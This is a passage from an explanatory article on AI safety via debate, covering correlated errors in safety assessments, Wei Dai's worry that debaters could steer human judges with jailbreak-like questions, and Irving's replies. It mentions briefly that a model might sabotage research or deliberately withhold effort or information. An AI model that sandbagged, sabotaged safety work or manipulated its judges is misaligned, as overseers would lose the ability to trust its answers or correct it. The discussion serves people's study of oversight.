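or about six in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that none of them can detect the danger if it is wrong. The chance that all ten clear the agent is then at least 10%. A reviewer could read every study, find no error in any of them, and still be far too confident.

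Debate and amplification don't solve this. They can split the assessment into smaller questions, but some of those will still be fuzzy. Combining the answers is also harder than in a simple debate, where each claim follows from its parts. Here, each answer is a probability, and combining them requires knowing which ones depend on the same assumptions, which may be unknown.

In most sciences, researchers correct bad judgments by testing them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and experiments helped to change their minds. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a company that wrongly judges an AI safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

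Bowkis and colleagues argue for their four reasons but do not measure how much each one matters. They suggest measuring this by having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find the errors with help from AI. They also assume that the agents are not sabotaging the research. A model that deliberately withholds effort or information weakens every method described here.

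### Questions nobody has faced before

People can also give bad answers because a question is unlike anything they have thought about. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, worries that debate will lead people to such questions, whether or not the debaters intend it. A judge might then give a confused answer, or need long philosophical reflection to answer well. A debater might even find a strange question that, like a jailbreak on a chatbot, gets a person to give a response she would never normally give.

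The debate safety case proposes keeping the questions similar during training and use, and continuing to train the system while it works. Dai replied that the trouble could start in training, as the debaters learn which questions win. He also thinks people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. If so, a judge who accepts one may carry the mistake into later debates. He expects that people can make philosophical progress on their own, but not while a powerful system is searching for ways to persuade them.

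Irving broadly shared the concern but was more optimistic. He thought people could sometimes formalize part of a subject, check the formal version on familiar questions, and then use it in place of some human answers. Dai objected that proposed formal solutions to philosophical problems have often looked right until someone examined them closely.

Irving answered that a theory can be useful even if it is wrong, as long as people know where it applies. Newtonian physics gives wrong answers at very high speeds, but physicists could see that it was reaching its limits long before they had a replacement. In the same way, a debater could argue that a question falls outside the conditions where human judgment has proved reliable, and the judge could decline to answer it. Recognizing that limit should be easier than answering the question.

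This would protect people from some of their own mistakes, but it would also keep them from using what the AI knows beyond the limit. Irving accepts that tradeoff as long as nobody needs perfect answers to keep up with competitors. If a rival acts on answers that nobody can judge, a developer who refuses to may fall behind.
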